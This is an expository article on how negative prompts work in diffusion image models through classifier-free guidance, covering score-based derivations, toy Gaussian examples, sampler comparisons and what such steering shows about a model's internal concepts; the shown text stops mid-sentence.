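# Negative prompts and classifier-free guidance: how they steer a model and what they reveal about it

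## Diffusion models, language models and what counts as a concept

A negative prompt is text that describes what a generated image should not contain. The user enters it alongside the ordinary prompt, which describes what the image should contain. Negative prompts are used with diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise from a random pattern in many small steps. They work through classifier-free guidance, a calculation that combines two of the model's predictions at each step. Language models have related techniques. One compares two sets of predictions for the next word, and another adds a vector to the network's internal values while it runs. Users and engineers use these methods to control output. Researchers have also tried to use them as evidence of what a model has learned and how it stores it, which is a much stronger claim than that the methods control output.

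*How does negative prompt work?*, a tutorial from Stable Diffusion Art, gives an ordinary example using version 1.5 of the image generator Stable Diffusion. The prompt "Portrait photo of a man" produced men with moustaches, and adding "without mustache" made the moustaches more prominent. Using the original prompt with "mustache" as the negative prompt produced men without moustaches. The tutorial shows sample images but does not report how often each result occurred.

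The negative prompt keeps moustaches out of the portraits without changing the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, so moustaches can return in the next run without it. Each run starts from noise, so the software isn't editing a finished portrait either. The tutorial pictures the set of all images of men with the moustached ones cut out. That describes which pictures can appear, but leaves open whether anything inside the network corresponds to "moustache" and whether the negative prompt acted on it.

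### From noise to an image

Training a diffusion model begins with spoiling images. Lu (2026), in a textbook on generative models, compares the process to a drop of ink spreading through water: small doses of random noise accumulate, typically over 1,000 steps, until nothing of the picture is recognisable. The noise is Gaussian (each number in it comes from a bell curve), and doses of Gaussian noise add up to Gaussian noise, so training can jump straight to any noise level t:

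xₜ = αₜx₀ + σₜε

Here x₀ is the clean image, ε is a sample of pure noise, and xₜ is the mixture. As t rises, αₜ shrinks and σₜ becomes the larger of the two.

The denoiser is the network that learns to undo this. Given xₜ, the noise level and a prompt, it predicts ε. Training compares the prediction with the noise that was added and adjusts the weights to reduce the squared difference. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) sets out the design behind Stable Diffusion, in which the denoiser works on a compressed version of the picture instead of on pixels. A separate network, trained beforehand, compresses the pictures and turns the finished result back into pixels. The arithmetic is the same in both cases, so "image" can mean either the pixels or the compressed version.

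No denoiser can recover ε exactly, because many clean images could have produced the same noisy one. The prediction that minimizes squared error is the average over these possibilities, so at high noise levels it corresponds to a blur of many possible faces, some with moustaches and some without. At low noise levels, few faces remain plausible, so the corresponding image is sharp.

To generate a picture, the sampler (the routine that runs the denoiser in a loop) starts from pure noise and, at each step, removes part of the noise the denoiser predicts. Removing all of it in the first step would produce the blur. Early diffusion models typically needed 1,000 denoising steps. In *Exploring Attention Sinks in Text-to-Image Transformers from Diffusion and Autoregressive Models*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran two newer models, FLUX.1 and Z-Image, with 28.

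### What the prediction has to do with probability

The noise prediction can also be interpreted in terms of the score, and most of the theory of guidance depends on this interpretation. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines the score of a probability density p as the gradient of its logarithm, ∇ₓ log p(x). For a noisy image, the score has one entry for each number in the image, and together the entries give the direction in which a small change raises the log-probability fastest.

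The link takes two lines. Fix one clean image x₀. The noisy versions of it follow a bell curve around αₜx₀, so log p(xₜ | x₀) equals −‖xₜ − αₜx₀‖² / 2σₜ² plus a constant. Its gradient is −(xₜ − αₜx₀) / σₜ², and since xₜ − αₜx₀ is just σₜε, the gradient is −ε/σₜ. Averaging over every clean image that could lie behind xₜ gives

score(xₜ) = −ε̂ / σₜ

where ε̂ is the ideal noise prediction. The noise prediction is the score with its sign reversed and its length rescaled, and subtracting noise moves the image uphill in probability. The equality is exact for an ideal denoiser. A trained one only approximates it, worst (one would expect) on images unlike those in its training data.

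Some models predict the clean image, or a velocity along the path from noise to image, instead of the noise. Lai and colleagues show that simple algebra converts each of these predictions into the others, so an argument about noise predictions also applies to these models.

Multiplying p by a constant leaves the score unchanged, because the logarithm turns the constant into an added term with zero gradient. A single score therefore gives the direction in which p increases fastest from the current image, but not how large p is there.

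### How the prompt gets in

A text encoder first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each into a vector called an embedding. In Stable Diffusion the encoder is CLIP ViT-L/14, which another project had already trained on images and captions. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) reports that the encoder has 123 million parameters and the denoiser about 860 million. The denoiser is a U-Net, a network that shrinks the image in stages and then enlarges it again.

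Cross-attention carries the text into the U-Net. In Rombach and colleagues' design, the model computes a query vector for each image position, and a key and a value for each text token. It compares each position's query with every key and normalises the results into weights that sum to one. The position then receives the weighted average of the values. *VSC* (2025), a paper on prompts that combine several objects, interprets each weight as the flow of information from one token to one position. On that interpretation, the positions around the upper lip should draw heavily on the token for "moustache".

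Attention weights need care as evidence, though, because a position can receive heavy attention and have little influence on the output. Many current generators have replaced the U-Net with a transformer that puts text and image tokens in one sequence and lets each attend to all the others. In the two diffusion transformers that Li and colleagues examined, attention concentrated at fixed positions, such as the corners of the image and the border between text and image, whatever the prompt. Disturbing some of those positions barely changed the scores of the resulting images.

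How much a model relies on its text encoder also depends on the network that generates the image. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's embedding with an average of that word's embeddings in unrelated sentences, keeping only its identity and position. An automatic judge then compared the resulting pictures with those from the full embeddings. For three diffusion transformers (Stable Diffusion 3, FLUX.1 Schnell and FLUX.2 Klein), the stripped version was at least as good in around 65% of cases or more on most tests, while the full version reached 70 to 90% by the same measure. For two older U-Nets, the stripped version was at least as good in only 0.2% and 4% of cases. Part of that gap could come from the different encoders, so the researchers also compared a transformer and a U-Net using the same frozen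 encoder, and got 68% and 26%. The transformers seem to work out how the words in a sentence relate to each other, while the U-Nets depend on the encoder for this.

In the moustache example, the tutorial suspects that cross-attention failed to connect "without" with "mustache". That may be right, but Stable Diffusion 1.5 is a U-Net with a CLIP encoder, and Spingarn and colleagues cite several earlier studies in which CLIP-style encoders registered the things a sentence mentions but largely missed the relations between them. The encoder could therefore have lost the negation before the denoiser received anything.

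### How a language model picks a word

A language model also starts by splitting text into tokens. *PatchLens* (2026), a paper on explaining model internals to non-experts, reports that Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct splits "Colosseum" into four. Each token becomes a vector, and a stack of layers refines it. The vector at a given layer and position is an activation. The sequence of activations at one position, from the first layer to the last, is the residual stream.

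The layers work by addition. In the notation of *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026), the activation after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_(ℓ−1) + (attention output) + (feed-forward output)

where attention brings in information from earlier positions and the feed-forward part processes each position on its own. Because every layer adds to a running total, a researcher can add something too, which is the opening that activation steering uses.

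After the last layer, the model rescales the activation and multiplies it by the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. This gives each token a number called its logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. Suppose the text so far is "The man stroked his" and the vocabulary has only three tokens, "beard", "chin" and "cat", with logits 2, 1 and 0. Their probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. The program takes the most likely token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again.

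Adding 10 to all three logits would not change their probabilities. Only differences between logits carry information (*Mechanistic Interpretability in the Presence of Architectural Obfuscation*, 2025), and the difference between two logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Similarly, multiplying the density by a constant does not change the score, because the score is the slope of the log-density. Subtracting one prediction from another makes sense in both kinds of model because both produce log-probabilities, or slopes of them, up to a constant.

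### Three things "the model's concept of a moustache" can mean

People who say that a model has a concept of moustaches, or that a negative prompt removed it, may mean any of three things.

They may mean a regularity in the outputs. Prompts that mention moustaches yield pictures with moustaches, and some portraits include a moustache even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Anyone can establish this by generating images and counting, without assuming anything about the network's internals. Two models with quite different internals could give identical counts.

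The word "concept" may mean a direction in the model's predictions. To find the direction for "moustache", one runs the denoiser on a noisy image at one noise level, first with that prompt and then with the empty prompt (a blank text input), and subtracts the second prediction from the first. The resulting vector indicates how the word changes the prediction for that image. For a language model, the counterpart is the difference between two lists of logits. Guidance uses this difference, but it is easy to read too much into it, because the subtraction yields a vector for any text, even "Tuesday". The vector is also specific to one noisy image and one noise level, so it may not be similar for another face.

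Or they may mean a variable in the activations, an internal state that tracks whether the picture has a moustache and that later layers use. Networks sometimes form such variables without being explicitly trained to. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes an image classifier that learned internal detectors for windows, wheels and car bodies while learning to recognise cars, although its training labels covered only whole images. Of the three meanings, this is the closest to what philosophers mean by a representation. *Use and usability* (2026), which compares the term across several disciplines, starts from an internal state that has content or stands in for something else. Machine learning researchers often call any vector inside a network a representation, and *Representation in large language models* (2025) objects that the term, used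 this loosely, is no longer useful for explanation.

A variable in the activations would help to explain a direction in the predictions, which would help to explain a regularity in the outputs. It is harder to infer the direction from the regularity, or the variable from the direction. A denoiser might draw moustaches correctly through many separate mechanisms, such as one for Victorian photographs, another for cartoon villains and another for older men, with no internal state common to them all, and the counts would look the same. Information can also be present in a network's activations but have little effect. The encoders that Spingarn and colleagues tested supplied plenty of sentence context, but the image transformers mostly worked without it. The following sections therefore specify whether they mean a concept in the outputs, in the predictions or in the activations.

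### Steering and probing

Steering means changing what a model produces, and it works if the output changes as intended. Probing is meant to find out something about the model, so it can work without changing any output, as long as it leads to a true belief about the model. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of interpretability methods for language models, separates the two jobs in its title.

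The logit lens is an example of a probe. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes how it applies the unembedding matrix to a middle layer's activation, as if it were the final one, to get provisional next-token probabilities. This doesn't change the model's output. Nor does a linear probe, which is a simple classifier trained to detect some property from the activations.

A method can intervene on a model without being a steering method. Activation patching, for example, copies an activation from one run of a model into another and checks whether the output changes to match. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) lists it with linear probes among the tools for tracing how a trigger phrase changes the language of a model's replies. Researchers patch an activation to find out whether the model uses it, and they choose the location and the comparison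 run to answer that question.

Users adopted negative prompts as a practical tool for removing things like moustaches from images, and clean-shaven portraits are enough to show that they work. The same portraits are evidence of a moustache variable in the model's activations only if a network without such a variable would probably have produced different ones.

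## How a negative prompt changes one denoising step

Classifier-free guidance is named after the method it replaced, classifier guidance, which Dhariwal and Nichol proposed in 2021. Classifier guidance pairs a diffusion model with a separate classifier network, which estimates the probability that a noisy image xₜ fits a label or prompt c. At each step, the sampler takes the diffusion model's score and adds w times the gradient of the classifier's log-probability, ∇ log p(c | xₜ). The score moves the image towards pictures that are probable in general, and the added gradient moves it towards pictures that the classifier assigns to c, more strongly as w grows.

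The classifier is inconvenient because it has to work on noisy images, so an off-the-shelf one won't do. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (Ho and Salimans, 2022) also notes that following a classifier's gradient is how people make adversarial examples, which are images altered to fool a classifier. Some common measures of image quality rely on a classifier, so good results on them might partly come from fooling it. The textbook *Generative Models* (2026) adds that a classifier can label a picture correctly using only a small part of it, in which case its gradient gives no guidance about the rest.

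### Two predictions from one network

Bayes' rule makes the separate classifier unnecessary. It relates the probability of a prompt given an image to the probability of the image given the prompt:

p(c | xₜ) = p(c) p(xₜ | c) / p(xₜ)

Take the logarithm of both sides and then the gradient with respect to the image. The term p(c) doesn't depend on the image, so it disappears:

∇ log p(c | xₜ) = ∇ log p(xₜ | c) − ∇ log p(xₜ)

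On the right are two scores, one for images that fit the prompt and one for images in general. A diffusion model can supply both. Each score equals −ε̂/σₜ, so the classifier's gradient equals −(ε̂_c − ε̂_∅)/σₜ, where ε̂_c is the noise prediction with the prompt and ε̂_∅ the one with the empty prompt. Putting this into the recipe for classifier guidance gives classifier-free guidance, or CFG:

ε̂ = ε̂_∅ + w (ε̂_c − ε̂_∅)

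The multiplier w is the guidance scale. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the formula returns the prompt's own prediction, which amounts to no guidance. Above 1, the formula extrapolates past the prompt's prediction, away from the empty prompt's. Ho and Salimans use 0 rather than 1 for no guidance, so a guidance strength of 3 in their paper is w = 4 here.

The method needs a network that can predict noise both with and without a label. Ho and Salimans train one by changing a single line of the training code, so that the program replaces the label with a blank for a random fraction of the training images. In their experiments on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, blanking 10% or 20% of the labels worked about equally well, and blanking 50% worked worse. Learning to predict without a label seems to take up only a small part of the network's capacity.

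Ho and Salimans call the ratio p(xₜ | c) / p(xₜ) an implicit classifier. It isn't trained separately, and the derivation doesn't require any part of the network to compute it. They also warn that the match with a classifier's gradient holds only for ideal predictions. If you follow a function's gradient around any closed loop, the increases and decreases must add up to zero. A neural network's outputs don't have to meet this condition, so the difference between two learned predictions is not, in general, the gradient of any classifier. Experiments showed that the difference is useful anyway, which wasn't obvious in advance because classifiers derived from generative models with Bayes' rule often do worse than ones trained directly.

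Zhao and Schwing (2025), in *Studying Classifier(-Free) Guidance From a Classifier-Centric Perspective*, question the original derivation's assumption that adding noise works the same way whether or not the label is known. They trained small models on one-dimensional data with two classes. In one version they gave the diffusion model the label, and in the other they paired an unlabelled diffusion model with a classifier. From the same starting noise the two versions took different paths, although in theory they should agree at w = 1. Zhao and Schwing blame the assumption, but it looks safe because the training program draws the noise without using the label. Imperfect training or the finite number of steps is a likelier cause. Their second finding matters more for negative prompts. With either kind of guidance, a large scale bent the samples' paths away from the boundary between the classes,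 where the label is most uncertain, so guidance favours unmistakable examples of a class over typical ones.

### Putting the negative prompt in the empty one's place

A negative prompt takes one substitution. Where the sampler would have run the denoiser with the empty prompt, it runs it with the negative one:

ε̂ = ε̂_neg + w (ε̂_pos − ε̂_neg)

Bayes' rule shows what the image now moves towards. For either prompt, the score of the image given the prompt is ∇ log p(prompt | xₜ) plus ∇ log p(xₜ). The second term is the same for both, so it cancels in the subtraction:

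−(ε̂_pos − ε̂_neg) / σₜ = ∇ log [ p(pos | xₜ) / p(neg | xₜ) ]

The ratio in the brackets is the odds of the positive prompt against the negative one, given the noisy image. Desai and Vasconcelos (2024) give this derivation in *Improving image synthesis with diffusion-negative sampling* and point out that a classifier should use the same ratio to choose between two labels. With an empty negative prompt, guidance pushes a portrait towards images that "portrait photo of a man" fits better than it fits images in general. With "mustache" as the negative prompt, guidance pushes it towards images that "portrait photo of a man" fits better than "mustache" does.

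The substitution therefore changes the positive prompt's influence as well as adding something to avoid. If the two prompts fit nearly the same images, the odds stay close to one wherever the positive prompt is probable, and, as Desai and Vasconcelos note, there is almost no push. Even a sensible opposite can fail. When they paired "an airplane standing on the runway" with the negative prompt "flying", the negative prompt helped from one random starting pattern but not from another.

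Desai and Vasconcelos base their own work on a second formula, which keeps the empty prompt and makes three predictions:

ε̂ = ε̂_∅ + w (ε̂_pos − ε̂_neg)

They consider the second formula better grounded because it starts from the distribution of all images and reweights it by the odds. They report that the first, which uses two predictions, gives similar results in practice at a slightly different guidance scale, and many image generators use it by default. The two formulas differ by ε̂_neg − ε̂_∅, a term that w does not multiply, so at a high scale most of the push is the same in both. At w = 1, however, the first formula reduces to ε̂_pos and the negative prompt has no effect, while the second still subtracts ε̂_neg.

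Most of the computation goes into running the denoiser. Over 50 steps, generation without guidance takes 50 runs, ordinary CFG takes 100, and the version with three predictions takes 150. The substitution also takes 100, so a negative prompt adds no runs for anyone who already uses guidance.

Some of the fastest generators normally run without guidance, which is equivalent to w = 1. Developers distil these models by training them to reproduce a slower model's results in one to eight steps. In *VSF*, Guo and Du (2026) turned guidance on for one such model, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo, and ran it for four steps at a scale of 2.8. The prompt asked for a Canadian winter landscape, and the negative prompt included "lake". The lake stayed, and the trees came out in garish colours. They add that with very few steps, the picture may even blend features of both prompts.

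### A worked example in two dimensions

A toy example shows how far the subtraction can go. Suppose an "image" consists of two numbers, the first measuring how strongly it shows what the positive prompt describes and the second how much moustache it has. The clean images for each prompt form a Gaussian cloud with variance s² in every direction, centred on (0, 0) for the empty prompt, (1, 0) for the positive prompt and (0, 1) for the negative prompt.

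Adding noise moves the centre of a cloud from μ to αₜμ and changes its variance to vₜ = αₜ²s² + σₜ². The ideal noise prediction for that cloud is

ε̂ = σₜ (xₜ − αₜμ) / vₜ

The first negative-prompt formula multiplies the positive prediction by w and the negative one by 1 − w. These weights add up to one, so the xₜ terms combine into a single xₜ and only the centres mix:

ε̂ = σₜ (xₜ − αₜm) / vₜ, where m = w μ_pos + (1 − w) μ_neg

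This is the ideal noise prediction for another cloud of the same size, centred on m. The centre is the same at every noise level, so an ideal sampler taking small enough steps ends with samples from exactly that cloud. With w = 7.5, a typical setting for Stable Diffusion, ordinary CFG and the negative prompt put the centre at

7.5 × (1, 0) − 6.5 × (0, 0) = (7.5, 0)

7.5 × (1, 0) − 6.5 × (0, 1) = (7.5, −6.5)

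The positive prompt's cloud and the result of ordinary CFG were both centred on zero moustache. The negative prompt moves the whole cloud 6.5 units below zero. If s is 1, that is 6.5 standard deviations from the centre of the positive cloud along the moustache axis, where the positive prompt alone would almost never produce an image. If the negative prompt only erased moustaches, it would have changed only the images that happened to lie above zero, because the average image had no moustache to remove.

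The choice of negative prompt also matters. If the negative prompt had been "man with a moustache", its cloud would be centred on (1, 1), because it shares the first property with the positive prompt.

| Formula | Centre if negative is (0, 1) | Centre if negative is (1, 1) | Denoiser runs per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| empty + w(positive − empty) | (7.5, 0) | (7.5, 0) | 2 |
| negative + w(positive − negative) | (7.5, −6.5) | (1, −6.5) | 2 |
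| empty + w(positive − negative) | (7.5, −7.5) | (0, −7.5) | 3 |

Whatever the two prompts share cancels in the subtraction. If both prompts mention a man, the version with two predictions leaves him at his unguided strength of 1, while the version with three loses him entirely because it adds the scaled difference to the empty prompt's prediction. In this model, at least, "mustache" is a better negative prompt than "man with a mustache".

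In the toy case, guided sampling also produces the tilted distribution, with density proportional to p(x | pos)^w × p(x | neg)^(1−w), which many accounts give as the target of guidance. This works because the clouds have equal variance. For most other distributions, guided sampling produces something different. Between equal Gaussian clouds, the log-odds also have the same slope everywhere, so the push is as strong on a clean-shaven face as on a moustached one. With real images, the denoiser's predictions change with the picture, and the difference between them may shrink or change direction once the moustache has gone. But the formula has no term that stops the push at that point, which is why some later methods add one.

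### Where negative prompts came from

Researchers were subtracting concepts from image models before CFG existed. Du, Li and Mordatch (2020), in *Compositional Visual Generation with Energy Based Models*, used networks that give each image a single number, its energy, with low energy meaning high probability. They trained a separate network for each concept and defined "c₂ and not c₁" as

p(x | c₂) / p(x | c₁)^α

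The second concept is needed because a density proportional to 1 / p(x | c₁) alone would be highest on images that look least like c₁, which are mostly chaotic textures. It also doesn't add up to a finite total. Du and colleagues write that "the opposite of alive may be dead, but not inanimate", so negation needs a context. They also gave negation a very small weight, α = 0.01. In simple rendered scenes, a model that controlled only an object's position produced a given colour about 20% of the time, and negating that colour cut this to about 10%. With faces, combining "smiling" with "not male" produced smiling women.

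Ho and Salimans wrote in 2022 that, as far as they knew, the negative term in their formula was unexplored and might have other uses. A month before their full paper appeared, Liu, Li and colleagues had extended logical "not" to diffusion models in *Compositional Visual Generation with Composable Diffusion Models* (2022) and arrived at the formula with three predictions. They could apply it to models others had already trained, including Stable Diffusion. They too noted that negation "can be ill-defined", since the negation of "dark" might be "bright" or random noise, and they used the positive prompt to keep the result looking like a picture.

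The version that needs less computation spread through Stable Diffusion web UI, a free program for running the model from a browser. Its wiki, which survives in a machine-translated Chinese copy titled *否定提示* ("Negative prompt"), explains the method with a few lines of code. The sampler already took two inputs, the encoded prompt and an encoded empty string, and the program replaces the empty string with the user's text. For a prompt such as "a castle in a forest", the user could enter "grainy, fog" as the second input. The program's author writes in the wiki that they were, to their knowledge, the first to use this approach, and that users liked it for getting rid of extra limbs. The project's description page, *Stable Diffusion web UI* (2022), listed the negative prompt by 30 September 2022 and added Liu and colleagues' method of joining prompts with "AND" about a week later. That order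 fits the author's account, although Liu and colleagues had published the formula that needs more computation in June.

Using negative prompts became a habit with version 2 of Stable Diffusion, released that November. This version had a new text encoder and more heavily filtered training data, and many prompts that had worked before no longer did. Stability AI's announcement *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) reported that negative prompts had "worked wonders" with 2.0 and worked even better with 2.1, but it said only that adding "too many fingers" with a negative weight "occasionally fixes" the fingers. Stable Diffusion Art's *How to use negative prompts?* calls negative prompts indispensable with version 2. Neither source gives counts, so they are better evidence of how people used negative prompts than of how well they worked.

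### Why "without a moustache" fails

Users needed a separate field because asking for an absence in the prompt often produces the unwanted thing. Guo and Du give the example of "a scientist who is not wearing glasses", which often produces glasses, sometimes more often than plain "a scientist" does. To check whether the text encoder loses the negation, they tested a small CLIP model using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way. "A dog running" and "a dog not running" scored 0.92, while "a dog" and "a dog running" scored 0.87. Inserting "not" therefore moved the vector less than adding "running" did, although it reversed the meaning. The test covered only one set of sentences, and Stable Diffusion passes the denoiser a vector for every token, so the denoiser may receive more information than a single summary vector would suggest.

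Replacing the encoder provides stronger evidence. Park and colleagues (2025), cited by Guo and Du, retrained CLIP on examples involving negation and put the new encoder into Stable Diffusion 1.4 and the larger SDXL without training the image generators further. The generators became better at leaving out what the prompt excluded while keeping the main subject, so at least some of the failure comes from the encoder and not from cross-attention. Guo and Du caution that a better encoder may not be enough, because the denoiser can associate two things so strongly that it draws both even when the prompt excludes one.

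A negative prompt avoids the encoder's weakness with negation because the encoder only has to process "mustache", without a "no". The sampler does the subtraction, outside both networks. A model can therefore respond well to negative prompts without any internal representation of "not" or of the absence of a mustache.

The arithmetic doesn't reliably remove things strongly associated with the subject either. Guo and Du used a language model to help write 200 pairs of prompts in which the negative prompt names an essential part of the subject, such as a bicycle's wheels. Ordinary CFG with a negative prompt scored only 0.30 out of 1 for leaving the part out, according to an automatic judge. GPT-4o, a language model that also generates images, scored highest in their comparison. It has no field for negative prompts, so Guo and Du added "but with no" and the name of the unwanted part to the request.

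## What images guided sampling produces

In the worked example with equal Gaussian clouds, guidance produced the tilted distribution. The usual argument that it always does so starts from the noisy images. At each noise level, the guided prediction matches the score of

p(xₜ | pos)^w × p(xₜ | neg)^(1−w)

so the finished images, the argument goes, must follow the same formula with clean images in place of noisy ones. That would make negative prompts easy to interpret: an image would become more likely the better it fits the positive prompt and the worse it fits the negative one, and nothing else would matter. The statement about each noise level is correct, at least for an ideal denoiser. The conclusion about finished images doesn't follow from it, and is usually false.

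### Why the order of tilting and noising matters

An unguided sampler works because the score at every noise level describes the same clean distribution with a different amount of noise added. Following the scores from high noise down to none therefore leads back to that distribution. To reach the tilted distribution in this way, the sampler would need the scores of the tilted distribution with noise added. Guidance instead adds the noise first and tilts afterwards, and Chidambaram, Gatmiry and colleagues (2024), in *What does guidance do?*, point out that the two operations do not commute.

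To see the difference, suppose an "image" is a single number and the clean images form a Gaussian centred on zero, with variance 1 for the positive prompt and 2 for the empty prompt. Raising a Gaussian density to a power multiplies its precision (one divided by the variance) by that power, and multiplying two densities adds their precisions. At w = 3, the tilted distribution has precision 3 × 1 − 2 × ½ = 2, so its variance is 0.5, and adding noise of variance 1 brings this to 1.5. Adding the noise first raises the two variances to 2 and 3, and tilting then gives a precision of 3/2 − 2/3 = 5/6, or a variance of 1.2. The sampler follows the score of this second, narrower distribution, which pulls samples too strongly towards the centre.

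*Understanding Mode Collapse in Diffusion Models under Classifier-Free Guidance* (Pfrommer, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) credits Yilun Du and others with first observing, in 2023, that guidance does not sample from the tilted distribution. Most of the later work is about what it produces instead.

### Two samplers, two results

*Classifier-Free Guidance is a Predictor-Corrector* (Bradley and Nakkiran, 2024) solves the example above for two standard samplers. DDIM is deterministic, so the same starting noise gives the same image. DDPM adds a little fresh noise at every step. Without guidance, and with small enough steps, both produce the same distribution.

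The calculation for DDIM is short. Call the clean variances a for the positive prompt and b for the other one, and let t be the variance of the added noise. A Gaussian with variance v centred on zero has score −x/v, and DDIM moves x by half the score for each unit of noise it removes, so

dx/dt = (x/2) × [w/(a + t) + (1 − w)/(b + t)]

The solution is that x² stays proportional to (a + t)^w × (b + t)^(1−w) along each path. When t is very large, this product is roughly t, the variance of the starting noise. At t = 0 the images therefore have variance

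a^w × b^(1−w)

which is 2^(1−w) in the example. The tilted distribution has variance 2/(w + 1), and DDPM gives (2 − 2^(2−2w)) / (2w − 1).

| Variance of the images | w = 1 | w = 3 | w = 7.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tilted distribution | 1 | 0.5 | 0.235 |
| DDPM with guidance | 1 | 0.388 | 0.143 |
| DDIM with guidance | 1 | 0.25 | 0.011 |

At w = 7.5, DDIM's samples have about a twentieth of the variance of the tilted distribution. Bradley and Nakkiran add that the two samplers often give similar pictures in practice, which their example can't explain. When they tried three clusters instead, the samplers' results became more similar as the clusters grew wider and overlapped more.

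They also found out what DDPM is doing with guidance. Each of its steps applies the guided score and adds fresh noise. Take half of the positive prompt's score out of this, and you have an ordinary unguided DDIM step. The score that remains is

½ × [(2w − 1) × score_pos + (2 − 2w) × score_neg]

Together with the fresh noise, this makes one step of Langevin dynamics, which samples from a distribution by repeatedly moving a little way along its score and adding a little noise. The distribution here is the noisy tilted one, but at a scale of 2w − 1, or 14 when w is 7.5. Guided DDPM thus alternates between denoising for the positive prompt (the predictor) and sharpening the contrast between the prompts (the corrector). Langevin dynamics would reach its target distribution if it ran long enough at one noise level, but the sampler takes only one step at each.

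The equivalence is exact only for infinitely small steps, and it doesn't cover DDIM, which is more commonly used with guidance. In a test with the image generator Stable Diffusion XL, 200 guided DDPM steps and 100 rounds of predictor and corrector gave similar pictures of a cat eating sushi with chopsticks. Bradley and Nakkiran wrote their algebra for ordinary guidance, but it works for any second prompt. A second prompt such as "mustache" affects only the correction half of a step, not the denoising half.

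### Past the edge of a class

Chidambaram and colleagues studied a case in which the tilted distribution doesn't depend on w. Suppose the images fall into two classes that never overlap, and guidance contrasts one class with the mixture of both. Any image in the chosen class has probability 1 of belonging to that class, and 1 raised to any power is 1, so tilting changes nothing. Guided samples still concentrate on the side of the class farthest from the other one. Chidambaram and colleagues proved that in one dimension, nearly all samples end up in a shrinking strip at the far end as w grows.

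The cause is again the noise, which makes the classes overlap at the start of sampling even though the clean images don't. Guidance then pushes the sample away from the other class, and at large scales the sample moves past the far edge of the chosen class before coming back. It comes back only if the scores in that region are accurate, and the training data contain little there. Chidambaram and colleagues constructed cases in which even a tiny error in the scores leaves the sample outside the data once w is large enough. This may be why pictures look distorted at high guidance scales.

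Lehman Pavasovic, Verbeek and colleagues (*Understanding Classifier-Free Guidance*, 2025) argue that the overshoot occurs mostly in low-dimensional examples. They analysed two Gaussian clusters whose centres move apart as the number of dimensions grows. Early in sampling, each path commits to one cluster. After that, the other cluster contributes almost nothing to the unconditional score, so the conditional and unconditional predictions nearly match and guidance has almost no further effect. In simulations with 10,000 paths, the overshoot was obvious in 2 dimensions and practically absent in 200.

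That is good news for ordinary guidance if real image classes are as well separated as these clusters. It doesn't apply to negative prompts, because the two predictions converge only if the second distribution contains the images of the first. Images in general include portraits of men, but images for "mustache" may include few clean-shaven ones, and then the two predictions can still differ at the end of sampling. In the example with equal clouds, the shift along the moustache axis would be the same size regardless of the number of other dimensions.

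### Three effects on a picture

These examples use simple shapes, whereas pictures vary in many related ways. *Towards Understanding the Mechanisms of Classifier-Free Guidance* (Li, Wang and Qu, 2025) accounts for this by starting with the best denoiser that is a linear function of its input. Such a denoiser can use only the mean image of a class and its covariance, which measures how strongly pixels vary together. In effect, it treats the class as a Gaussian cloud stretched by different amounts in different directions. The directions of greatest stretch are the principal components. At noise level σ, the linear denoiser keeps a fraction λ/(λ + σ²) of each component, where λ is the variance of the clean images along it.

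Write μ for a mean image and F for the filter that keeps these fractions. Guidance then adds two terms to the positive prompt's score:

mean shift = (w − 1) × (I − F_neg)(μ_pos − μ_neg) / σ²

contrast in variation = (w − 1) × (F_pos − F_neg)(xₜ − μ_pos) / σ²

where I leaves an image unchanged. Li and colleagues contrast a class with images in general, but any two prompts give the same expressions.

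The mean shift doesn't depend on the current image, xₜ. It pushes every sample in the same direction, roughly from the average of images in general towards and past the average of the class. As the shift grows, the features the images share outweigh those that distinguish them. The contrast in variation does depend on xₜ, and it has two parts. One amplifies what is already in the sample along directions in which the class varies more than images in general, which brings out features specific to the class. The other shrinks what is in the sample along directions in which images in general vary more, which suppresses generic features such as background clutter.

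Li and colleagues can solve for the whole path if both clouds have the same principal components. When sampling starts from very strong noise, the final variance along each component is λ_pos^w × λ_neg^(1−w), the same expression as for DDIM in one dimension. At w = 7.5, a component with twice as much variance under the positive prompt as under the other one ends with about 91 times its positive-prompt variance, while a component with half as much ends with about 1/91 of its positive-prompt variance.

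Li and colleagues tested this on EDM, an image generator with an ordinary nonlinear denoiser, using classes from ImageNet. They generated 1,000 images of a class with guidance and 1,000 without, and measured how far each image lay along the theory's directions. As predicted, guided images had larger values along the mean shift and the class-specific components, and smaller values along the generic components. Images of the tench, a kind of fish, typically show a person holding it, and guidance strengthened that pattern. The suppressed components were harder to interpret by eye.

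The linear account holds at high and moderate noise, from σ = 80 down to about 4 in EDM. The mean shift dominates in that range, and applying it alone changed the images in much the same way as full guidance. It also improved a standard measure of image quality, but too much of it made the measure worse again as diversity fell. The contrast in variation had milder effects that depended on the class. Suppressing generic components improved the scores for golden retrievers but hardly changed them for sports cars.

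Below a σ of about 4, the linear and real versions behave differently, with real guidance refining details without changing the layout. Li and colleagues could imitate this by recomputing the components for each noisy image from the denoiser's local behaviour and amplifying only those that the class prediction emphasised more. Amplifying all of the class's components often produced garish colours. They present this method as a rough approximation, so there is no comparable formula for the range in which fine details form, which may well include a small moustache.

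Their experiments also suggest that guidance has a purpose beyond sampling the correct distribution for a prompt. Without guidance, EDM's images of different classes resembled each other more than the training images of those classes did. Guidance may also correct the model's own errors, an effect that a formula assuming ideal predictions leaves out.

### Exact formulas

Jiang and Ma (2026), in *Analytic Distribution of Classifier-Free Guidance for Schedule Design*, derived an exact expression for the images that deterministic sampling produces. It isn't restricted to Gaussians or to any particular pair of prompts. The density of a finished image x is proportional to

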